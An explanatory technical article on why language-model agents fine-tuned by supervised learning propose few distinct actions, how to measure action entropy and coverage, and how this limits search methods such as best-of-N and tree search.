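# Getting diverse actions from a fine-tuned language model: temperature, instructions and the loss of output entropy

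## What search over actions needs from the model that proposes them

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a large language model at each step for the next action, such as a shell command, a tap on a phone screen or a move in a game. The program executes the action and includes the result in the next call. The simplest kind of search draws several proposed actions at each step and executes only the best one, which can make the agent more reliable without retraining the model. Any kind of search depends on the proposals being different, but models fine-tuned to act as agents often propose nearly the same action each time.

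### The agent loop

In each turn, the model writes an action based on the history, which holds the task description and every earlier action with its result. The environment, such as a terminal or a website, changes in response and returns an observation, for instance printed output or an error message. The program adds the action and the observation to the history, and the next turn begins. Mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent, runs this loop using only shell commands. According to *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), the model reasons in writing about the next step, then writes one or more commands, which run in an isolated environment.

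*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reproduces single steps from agents of this kind. In one example, the agent had to make a Python package work with NumPy 2.3.0 while keeping the package's own tests passing. By turn 22, the history held the earlier commands and their output, including a test that had stopped with "KeyError 'pos'". The action was a one-line shell command that printed lines 330 to 360 of the file where the error arose, and the observation was the text of those lines. At turn 60, the agent ran the tests again and all 18 passed.

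Researchers treat the model in this loop as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over next actions given the history, and write it π(a | h). *SWE-Master* (2026) uses this notation for a coding agent whose actions include listing files, editing them and running tests. The environment has a state (files on disk, running processes) that the model sees only through observations, and every executed action may change it. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mid-Harness* that a wrong package installation can therefore hamper all later steps, even when the model could have produced a better command. Errors also compound over long tasks. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that makes 80% of its decisions correctly. If it cannot repair its mistakes,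 its chance of getting through ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### From token scores to the probability of an action

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, which practitioners call a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, that is, positive numbers that sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which explains randomness in AI agents, gives the version with a temperature T, by which softmax first divides every score:

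p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. At T = 1, three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The program draws a token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, then the model computes new scores for the next position.

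An action is usually many tokens long. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the history and the action's earlier tokens. A three-token command whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.405. Most agents also write out their reasoning before they act, so the full probability of an action is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it. Different strings can also have the same effect. For example, `ls /app` and `cd /app && ls` list the same directory. Eight samples can therefore contain eight different paragraphs of reasoning and several spellings of a command, but only one distinct action.

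Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions. In bits, it is the sum over actions of −p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each action. With two actions, the entropy is 1 bit if their probabilities are 50/50, about 0.47 bits at 90/10, and about 0.08 bits at 99/1. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. When a program draws eight samples from a two-action policy, lower entropy makes it more likely that all eight are the same action. This happens less than 1% of the time at 50/50, about 43% of the time at 90/10, and about 92% of the time at 99/1.

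The NumPy step above came from a more varied set. The model proposed eight commands at turn 22. Three ran the example code from the task again, two re-tested parts of the package that already worked, and the other three were different ways of investigating the error. If the eight commands are counted as five different actions, the entropy of the sample is about 2.2 bits.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a standard way to adapt a general model to a job like this. Developers collect example responses, for instance the actions of a successful agent, and adjust the model's parameters so that it reproduces them. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in the examples. A token's loss is 0 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Training therefore moves probability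 towards the tokens in the examples and away from all others, including those of good actions that the examples don't show.

### Candidates and selectors

A candidate is an action that the model has proposed at a step and the program has not yet executed. A selector picks one candidate to execute. Zainullina and colleagues train a critic, a separate model that estimates how likely the agent is to finish the task after a given action. Bhandari and colleagues use a judge, an ordinary language model that receives the history and the list of candidates, without the reasoning behind them, and returns the number of the best one. A judge can also score candidates singly or compare them in pairs. With eight candidates, scoring each one takes eight calls and comparing every pair takes 28. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) also tests a plain vote, in which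 the program merges equivalent candidates and executes the most frequent. A vote treats agreement as evidence of quality, so it cannot select a good action that the model rarely proposes.

At turn 22 of the NumPy task, the judge could choose an action other than the most common one. All eight candidates included the remark that the failing test had nothing to do with NumPy, and five of them rechecked what already worked. The judge picked the candidate that printed the failing code, because the task required the tests to pass. Three of four runs without a judge ended with those tests still failing. If all eight candidates had rechecked what already worked, the judge would have had to approve that action.

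Bhandari and colleagues state this in general form, defining the value of an action as roughly the chance that the agent completes the task if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. The sampling gain in a state is the expected value of the best sampled candidate minus the expected value of a single draw. The selection error is the value lost, on average, when the selector passes over the best candidate. They prove that choosing among candidates improves the agent exactly when the sampling gain, averaged over the states the agent visits, exceeds the selection error.

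Suppose one action leads to success 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. A policy that proposes each with equal probability succeeds 60% of the time with a single draw, and nearly 80% of the time with eight draws and a selector that always picks the better action drawn. If the policy puts 99% of its probability on the weaker action, the success rate is 40.4% with one draw and 43.1% with eight. If it puts all its probability on one action, every draw is the same and no selector can improve the result.

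When the selector is poor, varied candidates can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise solve. In another case, the task was to merge user records from three sources, and the agent solved it in all four runs without a selector. With eight candidates, six used the field names that the task asked for, but the selector picked one of the other two because it also ran its script, and the attempt failed. Search therefore needs different candidates to help, but how much of the possible gain the agent gets depends on the selector.

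### Three kinds of search

One-step lookahead applies this choice at every turn. In the version of Zainullina and colleagues, the program draws K candidates from the policy, the critic scores each, and the program executes the one with the highest score. Drawing K candidates costs less than K times as much as drawing one, because they share one history and the model's input makes up most of the cost in long tasks. If all K candidates are the same, the agent behaves as it would without search, and the extra output and scoring are wasted.

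Best-of-N over whole attempts runs the task N times from the start and keeps the highest-scoring attempt. A narrow policy limits this method less, because small differences add up over a long task. An agent that departs from its most likely action 1% of the time will do so at least once in about 39% of 50-step attempts. But these departures happen at random steps, and seldom at the decision that matters. Bhandari and colleagues describe a data-processing task that allowed at most 30 files or folders per directory. Three of four independent runs put 330 folders into a single directory, and more attempts from the same policy would mostly have repeated the mistake.

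Tree search keeps several lines of action open at once. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree for a coding agent in which each node is a state and each edge an action. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly selects a promising node, adds new actions below it, estimates the value of the result and passes that estimate back up the tree. When a branch scores poorly, the search returns to an earlier state and tries another action. If the model proposes the same action again, the new branch only duplicates the old one. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, call this an "exploration illusion", in which the tree grows without reaching new states. Their agent operates a desktop computer, where two clicks a couple of pixels apart press the same button, so it adds a branch only if the action does something different from those already there.

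### When the environment cannot go back

Tree search needs to return to earlier states, and many environments do not allow it. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if its state cannot be saved at an arbitrary moment and restored later. They say this is true of the Docker containers that coding agents usually work in. Docker can save a running container, but the tool it uses does not reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. A search program could instead repeat all earlier actions in a fresh container, but that is slow and may end in a different state because timing and outside systems vary.

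Faster tools have since weakened the case for containers. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only the changes to files and memory since the last step. Its sandbox goes back to an earlier state in about 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for copying the files back and repeating the actions. A developer who controls the sandbox can now treat returning to an earlier state as an engineering problem.

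A more basic obstacle on live systems is that some actions can't be undone. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) note in *WebOperator* that a web agent may submit a form or delete an item, which permanently changes data on someone else's server. After such an action, their tree search discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. Running N whole attempts is also difficult when an agent works on a user's own computer because, as Bhandari and colleagues observe, there is only one such computer and no obvious way to obtain N copies. The remaining option is to choose among actions before executing one. One-step lookahead does this without copying the computer or undoing actions, but it depends entirely on the candidates that the model proposes at that step.

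### Eight samples, one action

A search program that samples several actions from a fine-tuned model may get only one distinct action. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on variants of tic-tac-toe, with one optimal move and a written analysis for each board. When they sampled eight moves per position, the entropy of those moves was close to zero, although many positions had several equally good moves.

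Lee and colleagues find that many steps of a web task are routine, such as filling in a form, and that extra samples there are rightly duplicates because only one action makes sense. Duplicates are harmful at the less frequent steps where several actions are reasonable but the model still proposes only one.

An agent's developer can raise the temperature, prompt the model for different actions, or do both. *Best-of-Q* (2026), for example, prompts the model for several candidates in a single call and instructs it to prefer different types of action, such as clicking a link and using the search bar. Developers who also control the training can fine-tune the model on several good actions for each state instead of one.

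## Measuring how many different actions the model offers

Before changing the temperature, the prompt or the training data, a developer should find out how narrow the policy is and at which steps. The developer saves a set of states from real runs and samples the model K times from the same prompt in each state. A script then extracts the action from every response, merges actions that have the same effect and counts the distinct actions that remain. K and the sampling settings should match those of the planned search, because a count taken at one temperature does not apply at another.

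Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, ran such a test on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard. They sampled eight actions at T = 1 in each of 54 states. The action entropy averaged 1.28 bits, equivalent to about 2.4 equally likely actions. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completed tasks, the average fell to 0.89 bits, or about 1.9 actions.

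Each sample should include the reasoning as well as the action. *State-OPD* (2026) compares two ways of sampling 16 responses in a state, either regenerating the whole response each time or keeping one piece of reasoning fixed and regenerating only the action. If the actions vary only when the reasoning does, the reasoning determines the action, and resampling the action alone will not produce more variety.

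### Which states to sample

For each game, Sha and colleagues test the model on 200 board positions, 100 from the fine-tuning data and 100 new ones. Low entropy on the training positions alone could be memorisation, but if entropy is also low on new positions, the agent will choose from few actions in use. They balance the positions by tactic, from immediate wins to quiet moves with no direct threat. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a mix of steps that search, edit, test and recover from errors.

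Long runs can dominate a random sample of steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by choosing one run per task at random and then two steps from that run. It draws 32 new responses at each step and excludes the original one. For its error bars it resamples whole tasks, since two steps from the same task are not independent.

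States from failed runs need to be averaged separately, because routine steps would otherwise dominate the average. The useful state often comes well before the visible failure. For the agent that put 330 folders into one directory, it is the step where the agent chose the layout. Zhou and colleagues sampled only early steps, which is a weakness of their test. Lee and colleagues found that samples disagreed more in failed web tasks than in successful ones, and that the gap widened at later steps.

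### When two actions are the same

An action's text is a poor guide to its effect. Nearly identical commands can do different things. For example, `sed 's/a/b/' notes.txt` only prints an edited copy of the file, but with the option `-i` it overwrites the original. Whether two commands are equivalent can also depend on context. The earlier pair, `ls /app` and `cd /app && ls`, is equivalent only if the shell doesn't keep its working directory between steps.

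The reasoning has to be removed before responses are compared, or almost every response will look new. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) samples 16 candidates per step for a software agent and compares only the part of each output that contains the tool call. *State-OPD* takes the text between two action tags, trims it, converts it to lower case and counts the distinct strings. That is good enough for ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, but in a Linux shell, lower-casing would merge commands that act on different files.

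General measures of text variety can even rise while differences in meaning shrink. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through successive stages of training. On story writing, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the version trained to reason, while a score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An agent developer who counted distinct strings could similarly mistake paraphrases for different actions.

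A simple rule for taps and clicks is to divide the screen into cells and count those in the same cell as one action. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among sampled actions for agents that operate phones, browsers and desktops. It merges two candidates of the same type if their points fall in the same cell of a 100 × 100 grid and any typed text or scroll direction matches. Each step starts with nine candidates, eight sampled and one greedy (temperature 0), and an average of 4.7 remain after merging.

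That figure probably overstates the number of different effects. On a phone screen of 1080 × 2400 pixels, a cell is about 11 pixels wide and 24 high, so a large button covers dozens of cells and two taps on it can count as two actions. Even taps one pixel apart count as two if they fall on either side of a cell boundary. The rule also needs adjusting to the task. On a set of recorded web tasks where typing acts on a particular field, Fan and colleagues also count the same text typed in different cells as different actions, because typing "Rome" into the departure field is not the same as typing it into the destination field.

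Zhou and colleagues use a similar rule, which they call a behaviour fingerprint. It combines the action type with a simplified form of any argument: rounded coordinates for a click or drag, normalised text for typing, and the direction for a scroll. They describe it as "a cheap proxy, not a semantic equivalence", since neighbouring clicks can hit different controls and distant clicks can hit the same one. Rounding coordinates to a coarser grid counts fewer equivalent actions as different, but it also merges more actions that really differ. Counting at two grid sizes shows how much the result depends on the grid.

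A language model can recognize equivalent actions that simple rules miss. Lee and colleagues use one to group candidates before a vote, because an agent that finds no answer may report "N/A" in one sample and "Not found" in another. Poor merging can lower the success rate. On one set of live web tasks, success under majority voting fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20. They think this probably happened because votes were split among differently worded versions of the same action.

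Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, prompt a model to judge whether a list of candidates contains "meaningful diversity". Their agent simulates the outcome of each candidate before acting, which is unnecessary if the candidates are equivalent. The judge is instructed to ignore small shifts in coordinates and changes in the order of independent steps, such as filling in a name before or after an email address. Different strategies count as diversity, such as using the search bar or browsing by category, and so do different screen elements that lead to different outcomes. With three Claude Sonnet models, this check removed 32 to 38% of the triggers for simulation as duplicates, although the agent was prompted to propose diverse candidates. The judge returns only yes or no for the whole list, so a developer who wants to count the different actions has to ask it to group equivalent candidates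 instead.

The most reliable way to tell whether two actions differ is to execute both from the same saved state and compare the results. A sandbox that restores states in milliseconds makes this practical for a few hundred pairs. The comparison should include the printed output as well as the files, because the output enters the history and affects the next action. On systems that cannot restore a saved state, a person can label a sample of pairs and check the rule or the judge against those labels.

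### From counts to measures

If action a appears n(a) times among K samples after merging, its estimated probability is n(a)/K. Putting these estimates into the entropy formula gives the empirical action entropy. If this entropy is H bits, the effective number of actions is 2^H, the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent draws are the same:

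C = Σ p(a)²

Its inverse, 1/C, is another effective number of choices, one that gives less weight to rare actions than 2^H does.

The quantity closest to what a search program needs is the expected number of distinct actions in K draws. All K draws miss action a with probability (1 − p(a))^K, so a appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p(a))^K. Summing over actions gives

D(K) = Σ [1 − (1 − p(a))^K]

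Suppose a policy has four actions with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. In eight draws, the most likely action is almost certain to appear, and each of the others appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.077. The expected number of distinct actions is therefore about 1.23. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the actions' chances of appearing at least once are about 0.98, 0.94, 0.83 and 0.57, and the expected number of distinct actions is about 3.33.

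| Measure | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy H | 0.24 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Average estimate of H from 8 samples | 0.13 bits | 1.53 bits |
| Effective number of actions, 2^H | 1.18 | 3.60 |
| Collision probability C | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Effective number of choices, 1/C | 1.06 | 3.33 |
| Expected distinct actions in 8 draws | 1.23 | 3.33 |

The formula also shows that extra sampling helps a narrow policy very little. The 0.97 policy needs about 40 draws before the expected number of distinct actions reaches two.

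Empirical entropy is too low on average when K is small, because the sample misses rare actions. For the 0.97 policy, 78% of eight-draw samples contain only the leading action and give an estimate of zero. An estimate from eight draws can never exceed 3 bits, however varied the policy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the bias for answers to questions, grouped by meaning, and *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) describes the same problem when most groups remain unseen.

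McCabe and colleagues test corrections that use the number of actions seen exactly once. If f of the K samples are actions seen only once, the actions seen so far hold an estimated 1 − f/K of the total probability. The Chao–Shen estimator, from ecology, scales the observed frequencies down by this share and gives more weight to actions that a sample could easily have missed. In the NumPy example, eight commands formed five groups of sizes 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The estimated share is 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%, and the correction raises the entropy from 2.2 to about 2.9 bits. On biomedical questions with ten samples each, the Chao–Shen estimator cut the mean squared error by 36 to 46%, depending on the model.

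Such corrections don't help when all eight samples are the same, because there are no singletons. Eight identical samples are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with the action having a probability as low as 0.69. With 32 identical samples, this lower limit rises to 0.91.

Two simpler measures avoid the bias. The number of distinct actions in K samples is already an unbiased estimate of D(K) for that same K. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* estimates the probability that two draws differ as

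1 − Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (K(K − 1))

which is an unbiased estimate of 1 − C. For most purposes, the distinct count at the K that the search will use is enough. It should come with the share of states that yield only one action, because an average can describe no state at all. If half the states offer one action and half offer four equally likely ones, the mean entropy is 1 bit, which suggests two actions everywhere.

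### Validity and coverage

A model can produce many distinct actions that are all useless, so the first thing to report alongside the distinct count is validity, the share of samples that the environment can execute. *State-OPD* excludes responses without a valid action from its count. Counting them would make a policy with more formatting errors look more diverse.

For the same reason, a fall in entropy can be partly an improvement. *BODHI* (2026) compares two models that find paths through mazes, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate another model's solutions. The reinforcement-learning model had lower entropy, partly because it put less probability on invalid moves, but it had also lost valid alternatives. It was more accurate than the imitator at first, but did worse when the experimenters blocked invalid moves for both. Karouzos and colleagues separate the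 two effects by also measuring diversity among correct outputs only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the lost diversity was narrowing among correct outputs, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems.

Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate is good. If the policy puts a total probability q on good actions, the coverage of K independent samples is 1 − (1 − q)^K. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over 50 actions, one of which is good, produces on average about 7.5 distinct actions in eight draws, but its coverage is only 15%. The policy that puts 0.97 of its probability on one action produces on average 1.23 distinct actions in eight draws. Its coverage is nearly 100% if that action is good, and about 8% if the only good action is one of the rare ones.

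The results of Zhou and colleagues show why entropy cannot be used as a measure of success. Reinforcement learning lowered the entropy of their desktop model, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 22.7% to 26.7%. They also fine-tuned two versions on successful runs found by search. The version with higher entropy (1.73 bits against 1.64) solved slightly fewer tasks (29.0% against 30.3%).

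Measuring coverage requires labels for which actions are good. Recorded demonstrations label only one good action per state, so other good actions count as wrong and coverage is understated. A developer can instead execute each distinct candidate action in a sandbox, let the agent continue from there several times, and record how often it completes the task. Fan and colleagues separate the steps where candidates lead to different outcomes, because a selector can't change the result at any other step.

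### One right action or a collapsed policy

In solved games, a program can list every optimal move, so it is easy to tell whether a policy's entropy is low because only one move is right or because the policy has collapsed. Zero entropy is correct when a player has only one immediately winning move, but across positions with three or four optimal moves it means that the policy has collapsed. Sha and colleagues leave out positions where every legal move is optimal, since any answer there counts as accurate. They also calculate the highest entropy that a policy with a given accuracy could have.

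Nobody has the full list of good actions in a terminal or on a phone, so the developer must get alternatives from a stronger model, the model before fine-tuning, or other successful runs that passed through the same state. The developer executes each alternative in the sandbox and lets the fine-tuned agent finish the task. If some alternatives succeed about as often as the agent's usual action, or more often, the policy has dropped good actions. If they all do clearly worse, the policy's narrow range of actions is probably justified in that state. The states most worth fixing are those where the usual action mostly fails and an alternative succeeds.

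Comparing the policy with a reference takes less work. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of human responses to the same prompt, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where they measured how similar programs were instead of counting exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. For an agent, the reference could be the actions of several skilled users in the same state. A ratio well above 1 would be a reason to run the sandbox test, but it wouldn't prove collapse, because some of the users' actions may have been poor.

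## Why supervised fine-tuning concentrates the next-action distribution

Supervised fine-tuning moves a policy towards the distribution of actions in its training data. The policy becomes narrow if the data show only one action for each kind of state. It can also become narrower than the data when training repeats a small set of examples many times. Researchers disagree about whether the loss function or the data causes this narrowing, and the gradient of the loss shows what each contributes.

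### What one example does to the scores

For a single example token y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p(y). At T = 1, substituting the softmax formula gives

L = log Σ exp(z(j)) − z(y)

The derivative of the first term with respect to a score z(i) is p(i). The second term contributes −1 if i is the example's token and nothing otherwise. The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂z(i) = p(i) − t(i)

where t, the one-hot target, is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token. Each update moves the scores against the gradient. The example's token gains in proportion to 1 − p(y), and every other token loses in proportion to its own probability.

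*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the training example contains the third token, the four scores change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, each multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, this update would raise the third token's probability from 0.2 to 0.43 and lower the first's from 0.4 to 0.26. The alternatives that were most probable before the update lose the most.

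### One action in the data, or two

Suppose the data contain many examples for the same state, and a share f(i) of them show action i. If each action counts as a single option, the average gradient is p(i) − f(i), which is zero for every action when the policy gives each one a probability equal to its share of the examples.

When all the examples show one action, the gradient reaches zero only if the model gives that action a probability of 1. Finite scores cannot produce a probability of exactly 1, so each update slightly lowers the total probability of the other actions. With two possible actions and plain gradient descent, the probability of the action missing from the examples eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so how much remains depends on when the developer stops training.

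When 70% of the examples show one action and 30% another, the updates cancel out when the policy's probabilities are also 70/30. The average loss is then at its minimum of 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of that distribution. A sharper policy would have a higher loss. At 99/1, for example, the average loss is 2.00 bits. The extra 1.12 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the policy, the loss added because the two distributions differ.

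Cross-entropy training therefore preserves two actions if the data include both, but removes an action that the data omit. Sha and colleagues confirmed this on their board games, where training on every optimal move preserved more variety than training on one move per position, with the same positions and number of examples.

### Where in an action the loss falls

Often only one or two tokens determine which of two actions an agent takes. An agent that has just seen a test fail might run `pytest tests/test_graph.py -x` or `sed -n '330,360p' graph.py`. The first token mostly determines which command it runs, and much of the rest follows from that token and the history.

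Suppose an action has 12 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.99. The first token has a loss of 1.74 bits and the other 11 together have 0.16 bits, so 92% of the loss comes from the token where the actions diverge. The gradient is also largest there, because p − t is close to zero wherever the model already gives the right token a probability near 1.

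If training raises that first token's probability to 0.99 as well, the average loss per token falls from 0.16 to 0.01 bits. This looks like a small improvement on a training curve, but the policy now almost never chooses an alternative in that state.

In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) found a similar pattern in worked solutions to mathematics problems. Fixed connecting words, structural tokens and specific vocabulary had much higher probabilities than the average token. They argue that preserving variety at such tokens is unnecessary and can make the model less accurate. In a shell command, for instance, varying the middle of a file name would only produce names of files that don't exist.

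When the agent writes its reasoning first, the token that decides between actions is usually in the reasoning. For example, once the model has written that it will rerun the tests, the command is nearly certain. Training on complete responses therefore concentrates the distribution over actions by concentrating the distribution over reasoning.

### How an agent's training data become narrow

*Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents*, a blog post from the cloud company Nebius, describes a typical recipe. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 72B Instruct, an open model, on successful attempts at software problems. Most of the problems came from a set of 3,300 issues in 1,300 code repositories. The researchers removed attempts with clear errors, such as malformed responses or misused tools, and dropped duplicate action sequences. They then kept only the 30 shortest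 attempts per problem. They trained the model on the remaining 2,700 attempts for six epochs, or full passes through the data.

The first reason fine-tuning narrows the next-action distribution is that most histories occur only once in the training data. Thirty attempts at one problem start from the same history, so the first step can have 30 demonstrations. But once two attempts run different commands, or the same command prints a different time, their histories stay different. By the middle of the task, almost every history in the data is followed by exactly one action.

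The teacher, the model that produced the attempts, can also concentrate the distribution. If it chooses the same action 95% of the time in a given kind of state, a student that copies it perfectly has an action entropy of only 0.29 bits in that state. Sampling the teacher at a low temperature narrows the data further, since a choice that is 70/30 at T = 1 becomes 84/16 at T = 0.5. Nebius collected its attempts from instruction-tuned models and from earlier versions of its own fine-tuned policy, so some of the teachers had already been fine-tuned in the same way.

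Keeping only successful attempts shifts the data towards actions that work more often. Suppose a teacher chooses equally often between two actions, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. Among the successful attempts, the split is 67/33. If the student learns this split and becomes the next teacher, the following rounds give 80/20 and then 89/11. The success rate of single attempts improves, but search has fewer alternatives for tasks where the usual action fails.

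Zainullina and colleagues limited this compounding in a later, larger version of the Nebius training. They started every round from the original Qwen model instead of the latest policy, and they chose the training attempts from the successes of all rounds so far.

Preferring short attempts can remove equally good or better actions from the training data. An agent that reproduces a bug before fixing it needs a few more steps than one that edits the code at once. If 30 successful attempts skip the reproduction, the data may contain no example of it. The same researchers found that when their critic gave more weight to distant rewards, the agent took more steps, missed fewer essential ones such as testing and reproducing the issue, and solved more problems.

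Two parts of the recipe counteract this concentration. Dropping duplicates gives equal weight to a sequence the teacher produced once and one it produced 20 times. The limit of 30 attempts per problem keeps easy problems, which yield many successes, from crowding out hard ones. Choosing the 30 at random would have had the same benefit without favouring short attempts.

### Repeated passes and unseen states

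In the first pass, every example is new, so the model can lower its loss only by learning patterns that hold across examples. From the second pass on, it can also memorise which action followed which history. Each demonstration then acts as a one-hot target, even where the data contain different actions for similar states. The Nebius model was trained on every attempt six times. Zainullina and colleagues also trained for six epochs, with 215 updates of 128 sequences each, or about 4,600 sequences per pass.

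Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured how repeated passes over the training data affect a model's answers to mathematics problems. They fine-tuned the open model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems, with only the final answer as the target. After each epoch, they sampled answers to 500 other problems and recorded the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct.

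| Epochs | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A developer who tested only single answers would have chosen the fourth epoch, but the second was best for a search with 16 candidates. These results come from question answering, so the best number of epochs will differ for agent steps. The same conflict can still arise whenever a program draws several candidates from the policy.

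Single-sample accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions because both are averages over many problems. On any single problem, a higher chance of a correct answer means higher coverage. But a model that always gives the right answer to one problem and the same wrong answer to another scores 50% however many samples it draws. A second model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on both problems scores only 10% with one sample, but 57% with eight.

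Over the four epochs, the model also gave increasingly high probability to its greedy answers on test problems outside the training data, and only a small fraction of its most confident answers were correct. The same happened on problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. This is possible because an update changes parameters that the model uses in every state, so training on one state can also change the scores in others.

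Easy examples contributed most to the problem. Chen, Raventós and colleagues estimated how further training on problems of each difficulty would affect test-set coverage, and found that the easiest problems were already reducing it by the end of the first epoch. An agent's routine steps may have a similar effect. They make up much of the data, and a probability near 1 is correct for them, so the model may learn to assign equally high probabilities at steps where it should not.

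### Is the loss or the data to blame?

Li and colleagues find two faults in cross-entropy. It takes probability from all alternatives, including good ones, so training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely. It also keeps doing so until the example's token has all the probability. Chen, Liu and Meng similarly blame the loss for pushing the model toward a single correct path. Both groups propose a modified loss that leaves more probability to alternatives. Li and colleagues call theirs GEM, and Chen, Liu and Meng call theirs SED-SFT.

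The choice of loss does matter when data are limited. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on the same set of about 61,000 examples, the average entropy of its next-token distribution was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. But both criticisms assume that the data contain only one correct continuation. When the data contain two, the updates balance, as in the 70/30 case. Li and colleagues accept this in an appendix, explaining that cross-entropy learns the true distribution when data are plentiful and does badly in fine-tuning because data are scarce.

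*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that GEM, the loss Li and colleagues proposed, has the same global minimum as cross-entropy followed by a rescaling of the scores. With the setting that Li and colleagues used, this is equivalent to training with cross-entropy and then sampling at a temperature of about 1.43, which turns a 70/30 split in the data into 64/36. An action that never occurs in the data has zero probability at either optimum, so GEM only slows the removal of such actions.

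Skobelev and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to collapse. Their theorem limits how far the model's collision probability C can be from that of the data:

|C(model) − C(data)| ≤ √KL

The KL divergence here is the model's extra loss on fresh data, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If it is 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities of the model and the data can differ by at most 0.1. Data with a 70/30 split have a collision probability of 0.58, so the model's must lie between 0.48 and 0.68. This rules out a 99/1 policy, which has a collision probability of 0.98.

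The guarantee is weak for long outputs because the divergence adds up over tokens. An extra loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens, and the theorem then doesn't rule anything out. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no useful limit for the programs in their experiments.

Training on a small dataset can leave a model's outputs too narrow or too varied. A model that has seen few examples leans towards the ones it happened to see, but a model that starts out more varied than the data may still be too varied when training ends. Experiments with 10,000 small models trained on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities showed both effects. In one language, the models started from random parameters and ended up too varied with the smallest datasets and too narrow with most of the larger ones. In the other, the models started from a narrow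 distribution, and after training on 500 examples their collision probability (the chance that two samples match) was about 4.5 times the correct value.

Their second experiment used the survey questions on which three of their four models had started out too narrow. They fine-tuned the models, which have 2 to 4 billion parameters, to answer as members of particular demographic groups. With more than about 3,000 training examples and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could make the match worse. On a US survey, the fourth model's ratio to the human collision probability started at a nearly perfect 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

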